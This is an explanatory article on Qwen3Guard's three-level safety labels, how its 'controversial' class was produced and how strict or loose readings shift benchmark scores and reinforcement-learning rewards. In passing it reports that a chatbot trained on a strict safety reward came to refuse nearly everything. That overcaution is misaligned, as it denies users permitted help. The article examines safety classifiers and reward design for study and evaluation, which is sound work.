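# Three-class safety guard models and the conversion of their labels into rewards

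## What a three-class guard model and a reward signal are

A guard model is a classifier that labels the prompts people send to a chatbot, or its replies, by safety under a stated policy. Companies run one alongside a chatbot to stop harmful requests from reaching it and harmful replies from reaching users. Most guards sort text into two classes, safe and unsafe. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard with a third class, controversial, for text that one policy would allow and another would forbid. The report also describes using the guard's labels to train a chatbot. A program converted each label into a number, called a reward, and the training favoured replies with higher rewards.

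Qwen, Alibaba's language-model group, develops Qwen3Guard in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each size has a version that checks complete texts (Qwen3Guard-Gen) and one that checks a reply while the chatbot is still writing it (Qwen3Guard-Stream). Willison's blog post *Qwen3-VL* recorded the release on 23 September 2025. Qwen's announcement recommends the Gen version for rewards, so "Qwen3Guard" without a suffix will mean Gen.

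Qwen's model card for the guard gives a short example. A user asks how to make a bomb, and the chatbot says it is sorry but cannot help. Given both the question and the answer, the guard writes three lines: a severity label (Safe), a category of harm (None), and a refusal flag (Yes, because the chatbot declined). Given the question alone, it writes Unsafe and Violent, and leaves out the refusal line because there is no reply to judge.

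Both verdicts are right because they classify different things. Prompt classification checks whether the user's message raises a harmful topic or tries to draw out an unsafe answer, while response classification checks whether the reply delivers harmful content. The guard still reads the prompt when it classifies a response, since a reply such as "yes, about twice that much" could be about flour or sleeping pills, but its verdict applies only to the reply. Reinforcement learning scores what the chatbot wrote, so rewards need response classification. From here on, "label" means a label on a reply.

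Qwen3Guard is a language model fine-tuned on about 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses. Each input contains a short safety policy, the list of harm categories, the conversation and the required output format. Eight categories apply to both prompts and responses, including violence, non-violent illegal acts, self-harm and copyright violation. A ninth, for attempts to override the chatbot's instructions, applies only to prompts. The model outputs its verdict as ordinary text, and a few lines of code extract the label, the category and the flag.

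### Three labels and two ways to read them

Zhao and colleagues define Unsafe as "content generally considered harmful across most scenarios" and Safe as "content generally considered safe across most scenarios". Controversial is "content whose harmfulness may be context-dependent or subject to disagreement across different applications". Harmfulness is context-dependent when someone who knew who was asking, and why, could settle the matter. It is subject to disagreement when services apply different rules even though everyone has the same facts.

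The instruction that the guard receives at run time defines a controversial reply more narrowly, as "not explicitly harmful, but could become risky or offensive depending on context or audience". Like the definition written for human readers, this one mentions context, but it at most implies disagreement between applications, through the word "audience".

Two policies can classify the same reply differently. Suppose a user writes that he will take ecstasy at a festival whatever anyone tells him, and asks how to lower the risk. The chatbot advises him to have the pills tested, take breaks from dancing, drink water in moderation and find a medic if he feels overheated. It doesn't tell him where to buy the drug or how to make it. A drug-advice charity would want this reply and would count it as safe under its policy. A homework helper for twelve-year-olds might have a policy that forbids any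 practical advice about illegal drugs, which would make the reply unsafe. A guard can't determine from the reply alone which policy applies. Controversial is therefore the natural label, though a real guard might well choose another.

Many uses leave no room for a middle class. A filter has to show a reply or withhold it, and public test sets generally mark each item as safe or unsafe. The operator then folds three labels into two. The strict reading counts controversial as unsafe; the loose reading counts it as safe. Switching from one to the other takes no retraining, since the guard's output stays the same and only its interpretation changes. (How the developers produced controversial examples for training is a separate matter, and it involved disagreement between models rather than a fresh round of human labelling.)

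With two classes in hand, the usual measures of a classifier apply. Precision is the share of the replies a guard flags as unsafe that really are unsafe according to the test set. Recall is the share of the unsafe replies in the test set that the guard flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

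which lies closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average would.

The same arithmetic works for the refusal flag, with "refusal" in place of "unsafe". On XSTest, a set of prompts for studying needless refusals, Zhao and colleagues report a precision of 90.7% and a recall of 98.9% for the 4-billion-parameter guard, which give their reported F1 of 94.6%. F1 does not count the safe replies that the guard correctly lets through, so a guard can score high on a test set full of unsafe text and still raise many false alarms in a service where almost everything is harmless. Moving from the loose reading to the strict one can only add flagged replies, so recall rises or stays the same, while precision can rise or fall.

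### How a reward changes a chatbot

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output and receives a single number for it, called the reward. Training then changes the model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. The chatbot being trained is called the policy model, which is easy to confuse with "safety policy", a term that always means the written rules.

To train a language model with rewards, the trainer has the policy model answer one prompt several times, with enough randomness that the answers differ. A scorer then gives each answer a reward. For a mathematics problem, the scorer may be a program that compares the final answer with the known solution; for safety, it can be a guard model. The training algorithm adjusts the policy model's parameters to make the better answers in the group more probable and the worse ones less probable, and the process repeats with the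 next prompt.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used algorithm of this kind, Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Its predecessor, PPO, trained a second network, often about as large as the policy model, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and uses the average reward of the group as the expectation. For a group of $G$ replies with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of reply $i$ is

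$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}}{\text{std}},$$

where "mean" and "std" stand for the average and the standard deviation of the group's $G$ rewards.

The numerator measures how far the reply's reward lies above or below the group's mean. The denominator, the standard deviation, measures how widely the group's rewards spread around that mean.

If the guard's verdicts on four replies to one prompt are converted to rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean reward is 0.5. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, is also 0.5. Dividing each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The table shows this group and three others, all of them illustrative.

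| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a reply receives the reply's advantage. The update raises the probability of those tokens in that context if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. To restrain these changes, GRPO limits how much a single update can gain from shifting a token's probability, and it subtracts a penalty when the policy model drifts from a fixed reference copy of itself.

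Some programs compute the standard deviation by dividing the sum of squares by $G - 1$ instead of $G$. This changes the size of the advantages but not their signs, so the first group in the table would have advantages of about ±0.87. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, the size of the group and the diversity of its rewards among the things the estimate depends on.

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an advantage measures only a reply's value relative to other replies to the same prompt. Training therefore makes a mediocre reply more likely when the others are bad and less likely when they are good.

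The last two rows of the table follow from this. When all rewards are equal, every reply sits exactly at the mean and every numerator is zero. The denominator is zero too, so programs add a tiny constant to it to avoid an undefined division, and the advantages come out as zero. Four safe replies and four unsafe replies thus have the same effect on the policy model, which is none (the penalty for drifting can still act, but it carries no information about safety). Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, make the point exact for rewards of 0 and 1. If $k$ of the $G$ replies earn a 1, the update for that prompt, leaving aside the two brakes, points from the unrewarded replies towards the rewarded ones, and its size scales with

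$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

This is the group's standard deviation again. It is greatest when the group splits evenly, and it vanishes when $k$ is 0 or $G$.

How often a group gives no learning signal depends on how predictable the policy model already is. If the model has probability $p$ of earning a 1 on a given prompt, all $G$ replies in a group receive the same reward with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With eight replies and $p = 0.5$, this happens in less than 1% of groups. With $p = 0.95$, it happens in 66%, so a chatbot that already answers a prompt safely 95% of the time learns nothing from about two-thirds of its groups for that prompt. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that when mixed groups are rare, the few that occur provide all of the signal, and the updates become erratic.

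Zhao and colleagues addressed the problem before training. They had the chatbot Qwen3-4B write eight responses to each harmful prompt in the WildJailbreak training set and discarded every prompt whose responses were all safe or all unsafe. That left about 13,700 samples for the mode in which the chatbot reasons at length before answering, and 6,700 for the mode in which it answers directly. They trained with GSPO, a close relative of GRPO that also compares replies within a group. Because the filter used responses from before safety training, a prompt that passed could still stop providing a training signal once the chatbot learned to answer it safely every time.

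### What a label means and what number it earns

GRPO needs a numerical reward, but the guard model outputs a label, so someone has to decide what each label means for the service, in particular whether a controversial reply is acceptable there, and what number to assign to each label. These two decisions are easy to confuse because, with only two labels, the obvious choice of 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe seems to settle both.

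The simpler of the two rewards that Zhao and colleagues tried gives 1 when the guard labels both the chatbot's reasoning and its final answer Safe, and 0 otherwise. This reward follows the strict reading. It also gives 1 to a polite refusal, and the chatbot they trained on it came to refuse nearly everything. Suppose a group has two safe and two controversial replies. Under this reward they get 1, 1, 0, 0, and the controversial replies each have an advantage of −1, so the update teaches the chatbot to avoid borderline answers. Under the loose reading, the same replies with the same guard labels all get 1, so the update is zero and the chatbot learns nothing about borderline answers.

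Mozilla.ai's software library any-guardrail separates the decision to pass or block a text from its risk score. According to the library's documentation page *Qwen3Guard*, a "strict" setting determines whether controversial text passes. The risk score is 0 for safe text, 0.5 for controversial text and 1 for unsafe text, regardless of that setting. Because a higher score means more risk, a developer who used it as a reward in GRPO without reversing it would train the chatbot towards unsafe replies.

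Developers who use the same guard also choose different reward values. One of the comparison methods in *RUBAS* (2026), a paper on training safer AI agents, turns Qwen3Guard's verdict into 1 or −1. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses the guard to compute a safety score, which is 0 for unsafe answers and can reach 1.5 on harmful prompts. On sensitive prompts the safety score is at most 0.5, and the chatbot receives a separate 1.0, also based on the guard's output, when it complies instead of refusing needlessly.

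## Defining the controversial class and labelling training data for it

A middle label can mean that safety policies differ on a reply, that the reply is only mildly harmful, that people applying the same policy disagree about it, or that the classifier is unsure. One of these can be true of a reply without the others.

One example is the ecstasy advice from the previous section, in which the chatbot tells a festival-goer to have his pills tested and to drink water in moderation. In the other, a user asks how to ride the bus without paying, and the chatbot answers that inspectors rarely board after ten at night.

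The drug-advice charity and the children's homework helper have opposite policies on the festival advice, but they agree on the bus reply because neither wants its chatbot to help people dodge fares. The potential harm from the bus reply is less severe, even though both policies forbid it, because a dodged fare costs the bus company very little, while a mistake in advice about ecstasy could kill someone.

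Three annotators will all mark the festival advice unsafe under the homework helper's policy and safe under the charity's. They could still disagree about the bus reply, because one reads it as help with fare-dodging and another as a remark about inspectors. If the chatbot had explained how to slip in through the back door, none of them would hesitate over the label, even though the harm would still be one unpaid fare.

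The classifier's uncertainty depends on its training. A guard trained on thousands of conversations about pill testing may put 97% of its probability on one label for the festival advice, while a guard trained on only a few may spread its probability across the labels. Retraining can therefore change the uncertainty even when the reply stays the same.

| | Festival advice | Bus inspectors |
|---|---|---|
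| Do policies differ? | Yes | No |
| Is the harm mild? | No | Yes |
| Do annotators with the same policy disagree? | No | Yes |
| Is the classifier unsure? | Depends on its training | Depends on its training |

The controversial label can cover four cases, and each should be handled differently. If policies differ, the operator should choose the strict or the loose reading. If the harm is mild, a severity score is more useful than a choice between two readings. If annotators disagree, they need a clearer guide, and if the classifier's confidence is low, it needs more training examples. When one label covers all four cases, an operator who picks the loose reading to permit festival advice also permits replies that every policy forbids but that the guard classified with low confidence.

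### Middle labels that people assigned

*ShieldLM* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), an early guard, tied its middle label to written rules. In a pilot study, the researchers ran existing safety tools on about 1,800 chatbot replies that already had human labels. GPT-4 did best, matching the labels 65.1% of the time. The researchers then read 50 of the replies on which GPT-4 and the human label differed, and judged 42% of them controversial. In a typical case, a user voices a prejudice and the chatbot changes the subject without correcting it, which is safe under a lenient standard but unsafe under a strict one.

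For the training data, annotators marked each reply safe, unsafe or controversial. Those who chose controversial also had to name the type of controversy and write two rules, a strict one that would make the reply unsafe and a loose one that would make it safe. In one example from their instructions, the chatbot is asked whether it would kill one person to save five, and it answers "Yes." The loose rule permits a reasonable answer to a moral dilemma, while the strict rule makes any answer other than a refusal unsafe.

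ShieldLM learned to apply these rules from controversial replies that were labelled unsafe when shown with the strict rule and safe when shown with the loose rule. Each of these replies probably also appeared once without a rule, labelled controversial, since the training set has 1,148 entries that are neither safe nor unsafe and 2,297 entries with a rule, almost exactly twice as many. About half the time, the researchers mixed in rules for other types of controversy so that the guard would learn to find the relevant rule in a list. On test replies with a rule attached, ShieldLM's verdicts followed the loose rule in 88.6% of cases and the strict rule in 93.4%. With the same prompt, GPT-4's verdicts followed them in 87.1% and 50.0% of cases.

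Zhang and colleagues also measured how much a change of rules can affect safety judgments. They collected replies from another chatbot, ChatGLM3-6B, to 420 hostile questions and had reviewers judge the same replies under a loose set of rules and a strict set. The reviewers judged 90.2% of the replies safe under the loose rules and 74.3% under the strict ones, a drop of about 16 percentage points. The questions were chosen to provoke bad answers, so the difference would probably be smaller for ordinary traffic.

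ShieldLM's guide lists seven types of controversy, and they are more mixed than the pair of rules suggests. Opinions on disputed politics, answers to moral dilemmas and a chatbot's disclosure of its own training methods are plain cases of differing policies. Another type is ambiguous wording, where two annotators with the same policy could easily disagree. Borderline content, such as an explanation of a sexual concept or a slightly sarcastic phrase, is closer to mild harm. Unverified medical or financial advice may be controversial only because the annotators lack the expertise to check it. Writing two rules turns all of these into questions of policy, which is convenient for the operator, but an annotator can't use a rule to determine whether a claim about a medicine is true.

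Two months after ShieldLM, *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2024) introduced a similar label. Annotators could mark a conversation Needs Caution when there was too little context to determine whether it was safe. The label was intended to avoid blocking ambiguous requests automatically. An operator could be "defensive" and block such content, or "permissive" and allow it, which matches the strict and loose readings. Needs Caution accounts for 3,461 of the labels in the dataset, or about 13%.

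Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's open guard model, one on data that counted Needs Caution as unsafe and the other on data that counted it as safe. An operator who changed policy would therefore have to switch models, a switch that Qwen3Guard makes unnecessary.

The annotators at NVIDIA labelled whole conversations, without labelling the prompt and the reply separately. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to reward replies, because a polite refusal to explain bomb-making could receive the question's label. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) addressed this problem by using three language models to label replies. When the human vote on a conversation was unsafe, the models judged whether the reply itself was harmful, and the majority answer became its label. Annotators could still choose Needs Caution, but the researchers reduced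 the votes to safe and unsafe, and the guard they trained predicts only those two classes.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* calls its controversial label "novel", but AEGIS, one of the benchmarks in the report, had used a third label that could be read two ways about a year and a half earlier. The newer contribution is a way of producing such labels for more than a million samples without asking people to judge each one. Zhang and colleagues had named their own method's dependence on human annotation as an obstacle because annotation is hard to scale.

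### How Qwen built its training set

Replies make up 58.8% of Qwen3Guard's training samples, and prompts make up the rest. About 27% of the data is in Chinese and 22% is in English. To get more data in other languages, the Qwen team translated existing samples into 15 of them with its own translation model, then checked the translations with automatic tests and some manual review.

The team used language models to generate many of the prompts, giving them seed examples for each category of harm and keywords such as "TNT" to vary the wording. It also paired unsafe prompts with similarly worded harmless ones, such as "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake", so that the guard would not learn to associate the word "make" with harm. Unsafe replies were harder to obtain, since chatbots with safety training rarely produce them. The team generated these with base models, which are trained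 to continue text but not to act as assistants.

Several Qwen models then labelled the unlabelled samples, and the team combined their answers by vote, using a small set of hand-labelled samples as a reference. The resulting safety labels reached an F1 above 0.9 against human labels on a validation set. This high overall score could still hide poor performance on the controversial class, because controversial samples were scarce at this stage in both the human-labelled and synthetic data. The models also come from one family, so they probably share some mistakes that voting cannot remove.

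To enlarge the controversial class, the team used disagreement between deliberately biased models:

1. Divide the training data evenly into two parts, A and B.
2. Train two models on part A with different proportions of safe and unsafe samples, so that one (the strict model) leans towards Unsafe and the other (the loose model) leans towards Safe.
3. Label part B with both models. If their labels agree, keep the shared label. If they conflict, mark the sample Controversial.
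4. Swap the parts, so that two models trained on B label A.

The division matters because a model can memorise its training examples. If the strict and loose models labelled samples they were trained on, both might repeat the memorised labels, and their labels would rarely conflict.

The Qwen team says it assigned the labels by majority vote, but it is unclear how this worked, since two models can only agree or tie. The sample's existing label may count as a third vote, but then every conflict between safe and unsafe would have a majority, and it is hard to see how the conflicts would be labelled controversial.

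### Why a conflict marks a boundary

The method relies on a pattern the Qwen team noticed in preliminary experiments. A model trained on twice as many safe samples was more permissive than one trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe samples, and it labelled some borderline test items Safe that the other model labelled Unsafe.

Elementary probability predicts this. Let $q$ be the probability of Unsafe that an ideal classifier would assign to a sample after training on balanced data. Now retrain it with $s$ safe samples for every unsafe one, drawn at random within each class. By Bayes' rule, the new probability $q_s$ satisfies

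$$\frac{q_s}{1-q_s} = \frac{1}{s}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The classifier chooses Unsafe when the left side exceeds 1, which happens when $q > s/(1+s)$. This threshold is 2/3 with twice as many safe samples as unsafe ones ($s = 2$) and 1/3 with half as many ($s = 1/2$). Two such models disagree only on samples with $q$ between 1/3 and 2/3. A real neural network follows the formula only roughly, but the team observed a shift in the same direction.

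The October 2025 version of *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* contradicts this in its description of the models. It says the strict model trained on an "enriched proportion of Safe samples" and the loose model on an enriched proportion of unsafe ones, yet the strict model tended to predict Unsafe. The caption of the diagram that illustrates the procedure mentions reweighted samples but doesn't give the direction. The most likely explanation is that someone swapped the two descriptions. If so, the published labels are unaffected, because the two models disagree on the same samples whichever one is called strict. Anyone reproducing the method should still give the strict model more unsafe samples, and check on held-out data that it flags more than the loose one.

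The size of the controversial class also depends partly on the ratios the developer chooses. Ratios of 4 to 1 and 1 to 4 would widen the class to all samples with $q$ between 0.2 and 0.8, even if no policy changed. The Qwen team tuned its ratios on a validation set to get the most conservative and the most permissive behaviour, but does not report the values it chose.

The procedure therefore finds cases where a classifier's decision is easily changed. This is the classifier's uncertainty, the last of the four meanings in the table above, and it can miss differences between policies altogether. Suppose the voting models had nearly always marked harm-reduction advice as safe. The festival advice might then have a $q$ of 0.1, the strict and loose models would both answer Safe, and the label would not show that the advice is unacceptable for the homework helper. Conversely, if the bus reply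 were in a dialect that the models handle badly, its $q$ might be 0.5 and the strict and loose models might disagree, even though every policy in the example forbids the reply.

There are still reasons to expect the boundary to overlap with real disputes over policy. When training data come from sources with different standards, similar replies carry opposite labels, and a classifier trained on them will assign such replies probabilities near the middle. Public test sets provide some evidence of differing standards, since the strict reading matches the labels of some sets better and the loose reading matches others better. The controversial class therefore probably contains many replies on which policies differ, but this evidence doesn't show what share of the class they make up.

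ShieldLM's pair of rules suggests a way to test the controversial class. A developer could draw a few hundred samples from the class and ask annotators to write, for each one, a plausible policy that would permit it and another that would forbid it. The share of samples for which nobody could write both policies would estimate how often the procedure had labelled a sample controversial for some reason other than a difference in policy.

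### What distillation added

The Qwen team then refined the new labels by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's judgements. It again split the data in two and used models trained on one part to correct the labels of the other, with Qwen3-32B as the teacher.

The gains for the 4-billion-parameter guard were small. On seven sets of prompts, its average F1 rose by 0.47 points under the strict reading and 1.10 under the loose one. On seven sets of replies, it rose by 0.50 and 0.76. The strict gain on prompts came entirely from ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, where F1 rose by 3.3 points. The changes on the other six sets cancelled out. Results for replies were more evenly spread, with the largest strict gain, 1.5 points, on a set that contains chatbots' reasoning. On XSTest, the strict score rose by 1.1 points and the loose score fell by 1.3.

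The team attributes the improvement to the removal of labelling errors, which is plausible. But these test sets have only two classes, so they cannot directly measure whether the controversial labels became more accurate. Using a single teacher might even make those labels less useful. If a sample was labelled controversial because policies really differ on it, a teacher that consistently applies one view could "correct" the label to safe or unsafe. The decision boundary would become cleaner, but the guard would lose some of its ability to identify content on which policies differ.

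### Scales with more than three levels

Developers can record how harmful a reply is by defining levels of harm directly. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) sets out five levels, from 0 for safe to 4 for the most severe, with separate criteria for each of 11 topics. Its opening example is a question about building a bomb. The replies range from a refusal, through a discussion of why bombs are illegal, a general outline of the process and step-by-step instructions, to instructions with links to suppliers and encouragement to use the bomb.

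Seven properties of a reply guide the levels:

- whether its intention is educational or malicious
- whether it discusses a harmful act, gives instructions for it or endorses it
- whether it affects individuals or whole groups
- whether it is harmful in any context or only in some
- whether it reports facts or gives opinions
- whether it warns against the harm or supports it
- whether its descriptions are graphic

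For invasions of privacy, level 1 is discussion, level 2 is general instructions, level 3 is detailed instructions and level 4 is instructions ready to act on. Dependence on context is one of seven properties here, whereas it is half of Qwen's definition of controversial.

Producing examples at a chosen severity level was difficult because safety-trained chatbots refuse, and tricking them gives little control over severity. Yin and colleagues had language models rewrite harmful replies at each level, and human annotators kept the ones that matched the criteria, between 273 and 502 per level. The researchers then fine-tuned separate models for each level on these small sets and used them to write replies in bulk. In the training data, a reply's severity label is the level of the model that wrote it. People checked every label in the test set of 988 replies.

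When the researchers included replies at level 1, the lowest harmful level, as unsafe examples in the safe-or-unsafe part of the training, the guard improved on their own test set but got worse on public ones. They suspected that other policies count such replies as safe, so they left them out. Results from other guards fit this suspicion. Llama Guard 3 flagged 10.2% of the level 1 replies as unsafe, WildGuard 6.5% and GPT-4o 21.1%, compared with 46.4%, 50.0% and 68.5% at level 2. Mild harm and differing policies are separate ideas, but they often coincide because services tend to start forbidding content at a low level of harm.

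A scale can also be based on disagreement between guards. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents 1.5 million judgements about images, requests that refer to images, and chatbots' replies to those requests. The researchers ran three guards on the requests and replies: Qwen3Guard, which has three labels, and GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4, which have two each. They sorted the $3 \times 2 \times 2 = 12$ possible combinations of verdicts into five levels. To place the mixed verdicts, they used two existing datasets to calculate how often humans had labelled examples with each combination as unsafe.

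| Level | Requests with an unsafe human label | Replies with an unsafe human label |
|---|---|---|
| Safe core | 2.7% | 6.6% |
| Safe leaning disputed | 21.1% | 29.8% |
| Boundary uncertain | 55.8% | 48.5% |
| Unsafe leaning disputed | 84.7% | 76.9% |
| Unsafe core | 96.5% | 96.6% |

The steady rise down each column is weaker evidence than it appears, since the researchers used the same data to group the combinations. More importantly, the percentages measure how likely a reply is to count as unsafe, not how harmful it is. If all three guards flag plain advice on dodging a bus fare, it goes in the unsafe core along with instructions for making a bomb. BingoGuard's criteria are meant to separate the two.

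Wang and colleagues suggest that the guards may disagree because they differ in ability or because they apply different criteria. In their set-up, missing information could also be a cause, because Qwen3Guard reads only text while the other two guards also receive the image. For example, a text-only guard could label "How do I use this?" safe, while a guard that also receives a photograph of a weapon could label it unsafe. Choosing a different policy would not resolve that disagreement.

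Newer guard models have adopted Qwen's controversial label. Those trained on SafeAtlas-VL include a component that imitates Qwen3Guard's three labels, and in the largest version it matches them about 87% of the time. Because the component learns from Qwen3Guard's output, its training labels include Qwen3Guard's mistakes. Wang and colleagues compare their dataset with eight earlier multimodal ones. Two of these (BeaverTails-V and VLSU) have three safety levels, while the others have two, four or only pairwise preferences. Developers have not agreed on a common middle class, and a label from one scheme can't safely replace a label from another.

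### What an annotation guide has to settle

A guide for annotators should first state what they are judging, which for rewards is the reply. The AEGIS data show the problem that arises when this is left out, and a guide can prevent it by including a few worked examples of harmless replies to harmful questions.

Labelling then needs at least two written reference policies, one permissive and one restrictive, drawn from services that might really use the guard. An annotator may label a reply controversial only when the permissive policy allows it and the restrictive policy forbids it, and should record the relevant rule from each. This borrows ShieldLM's method, but annotators don't have to invent new rules for every reply. It also makes the two readings meaningful, since an operator who selects the strict reading can look up what it forbids.

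The labelling guide should state what annotators are to assume about the user when context is missing. A question about the lethal dose of a painkiller may come from a nurse, a novelist or someone in danger, and annotators who each imagine a different person will disagree for no useful reason. The guide could have them assume an anonymous adult unless the conversation indicates otherwise, or each reference policy could specify its own audience. The guide should also cover replies that may be at fault for what they leave out, because otherwise each annotator has to make up a rule. ShieldLM's annotators, for example, treated a reply that failed to challenge a prejudiced remark as potentially controversial.

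Severity belongs in a separate field. A reply that both policies forbid is unsafe even if the harm is trivial, which a low severity score can record. Annotators also need a way to report that they cannot judge a reply, perhaps because it depends on chemistry they don't know. Without one, they are likely to label such replies controversial, filling the class with cases that an expert should judge.

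The guide should also explain what happens when annotators using the same policies choose different labels. Someone has to review those cases, because a split vote may come from a careless reading or an unclear rule as easily as from a real difference between policies. Conflicts between models need the same review. They are a cheap way to find replies that a person should check, and a developer who can't afford to have people label a million samples could still have them review a few thousand of the conflicts. Keeping the original votes alongside the final label lets later users check how it was chosen.

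Under such a guide, the festival advice is controversial, and the charity's rule and the homework helper's are recorded as conflicting. A reviewer decides whether the bus reply amounts to help with fare-dodging, and labels it unsafe with low severity if it does and safe otherwise.

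## Reading controversial as safe or as unsafe

On a test set with two labels, a guard's score depends on how the evaluator treats controversial verdicts. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 replies, human annotators label 300 as unsafe. A guard labels 220 replies Unsafe, including 200 of those 300, and another 150 Controversial, including 60 of the 300.

Under the loose reading, which counts controversial as safe, the guard flags 220 replies with 91% precision and 67% recall. Under the strict reading, which counts it as unsafe, the guard flags 370 replies with 70% precision and 87% recall. F1 changes little, from 76.9% to 77.6%, although the strict reading adds 90 false alarms and 60 correct flags.

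F1 can be written as twice the number of correct flags divided by the number of flagged replies plus the number of unsafe ones. In the example, the loose reading gives $400/520$. The strict reading adds 120 to the top and 150 to the bottom, and the fraction grows because $120/150$ is larger than $400/520$. In general, if $c$ is the share of controversial replies that the test set counts as unsafe, the strict reading has the higher F1 exactly when

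$$c > \frac{F_1^{\text{loose}}}{2}.$$

If F1 is 80% under the loose reading, the strict reading raises it when $c$, the share of controversial replies that are actually unsafe, exceeds 40%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, improves only when $c$ exceeds 50%. A higher F1 under the strict reading therefore doesn't prove that most of the controversial replies were unsafe.

*RealGuard* (2026), which introduces a competing guard, includes results for Qwen3Guard in both readings. For the 4-billion-parameter version, averages over several test sets were:

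| | Recall | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, loose | 78.3% | 91.3% | 83.7% |
| Prompts, strict | 94.6% | 85.7% | 76.6% |
| Replies, loose | 73.9% | 83.3% | 78.8% |
| Replies, strict | 82.4% | 83.8% | 81.1% |

These averages give a rough estimate of $c$ of a little over half for replies and probably under a third for prompts. A service that checks both could reasonably use the loose reading for prompts and the strict one for replies.

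### How far the two readings differ

On English text, the two readings differ most in prompt classification. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the 8-billion-parameter guard an F1 of 91.4 on Aegis under the strict reading and 76.0 under the loose one. On OpenAI Moderation, the loose reading scores higher, with 68.8 strict and 81.3 loose. Wang and colleagues ran the same guard on OpenAI Moderation in their own software and got 68.2 and 80.8, so the gap doesn't come from Qwen's evaluation code.

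Zhao and colleagues attribute the reversal to the policies behind the test sets. Some developers let borderline prompts through and rely on the chatbot to answer them safely, which the report calls "trust-but-verify". Others block a risky prompt before the chatbot sees it, even if the answer would have been harmless. There is less room for this disagreement over replies because there is no later step to rely on.

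The gap is wider still on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts. The 8-billion-parameter guard averages 85.0 over 40 languages under the strict reading. The loose average, which the Qwen team does not report, works out at about 48.8. Differing policies may not explain all of this. RTP-LX covers much the same material in every language, yet the gap is 17 points in English, 12 in Spanish and 45 in Arabic. If the controversial label reflected only a disagreement over policy, the gaps should be more alike. A guard that is less sure of itself in Arabic, and so moves more text into the middle class, would produce this pattern. (Native speakers adapted the prompts instead of translating them word for word, which could account for some of the variation.)

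The strict reading also doesn't suit multilingual text in general. In a multilingual comparison in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the same guard averages 87.1 under the loose reading and 78.9 under the strict one, and the loose reading scores higher in each of the ten languages listed separately. On ToxicChat, the loose reading scores about 14 points higher on the English original and 11 points higher on a Chinese translation, so a test set's labeling standard seems to matter more than its language.

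For English replies, scores under the two readings differ by 6.3 points on SafeRLHF and by no more than 1.6 on the other six sets. On PolyGuard-Response, a multilingual set, the largest gap is 2 points. Since rewards depend on reply labels, a trainer might conclude that the choice of reading hardly matters.

The number of flagged replies suggests otherwise. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) put each of 8,270 harmful prompts to three Arabic chatbots in standard Arabic and five regional varieties, and used Qwen3Guard to judge the replies.

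| Chatbot | Controversial replies | Unsafe replies | Flagged, loose | Flagged, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 | 1,431 | 760 | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| Fanar 2 | 2,500 | 2,075 | 4.2% | 9.2% |
| Karnak 1 | 5,292 | 4,531 | 9.1% | 19.8% |

The chatbots rank in the same order under both readings, but the strict reading counts two to three times as many of each chatbot's replies as unsafe. F1 can stay nearly the same despite a change of this size. When $c$ is close to half the F1 under the loose reading, the extra correct flags and the extra false alarms offset each other, however many replies move from safe to unsafe.

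### An average over the better readings

Qwen's headline result for English prompts is an average F1 of 90.0 for the 8-billion-parameter guard. Zhao and colleagues averaged the scores from whichever reading did better on each test set. The table shows the effect of choosing the reading this way and includes, for comparison, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, a multilingual two-label guard with the best previous average. The averages for the two fixed readings are calculated from the seven scores above them and do not appear in Qwen's report.

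| Prompt test set | Strict | Loose | Better reading | PolyGuard-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 74.1 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 91.4 | 90.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.1 | 86.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.9 | 88.1 |
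| **Average** | **86.2** | **86.3** | **90.0** | **87.0** |

Qwen3Guard scores slightly below PolyGuard whether controversial is always read as safe or always read as unsafe. Its 3-point lead appears only when the reading can change from one test set to the next, and PolyGuard's labels allow only one reading. The Qwen team discloses the method in the table captions and underlines the selected scores, but the chart on the first page of the report shows only averages.

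The lead on replies doesn't depend on the selection. The strict reading alone averages about 83.6 on the seven English sets, almost the same as the published 83.9, and the loose reading averages about 82.4. WildGuard, the best of the earlier guards, scores 79.9.

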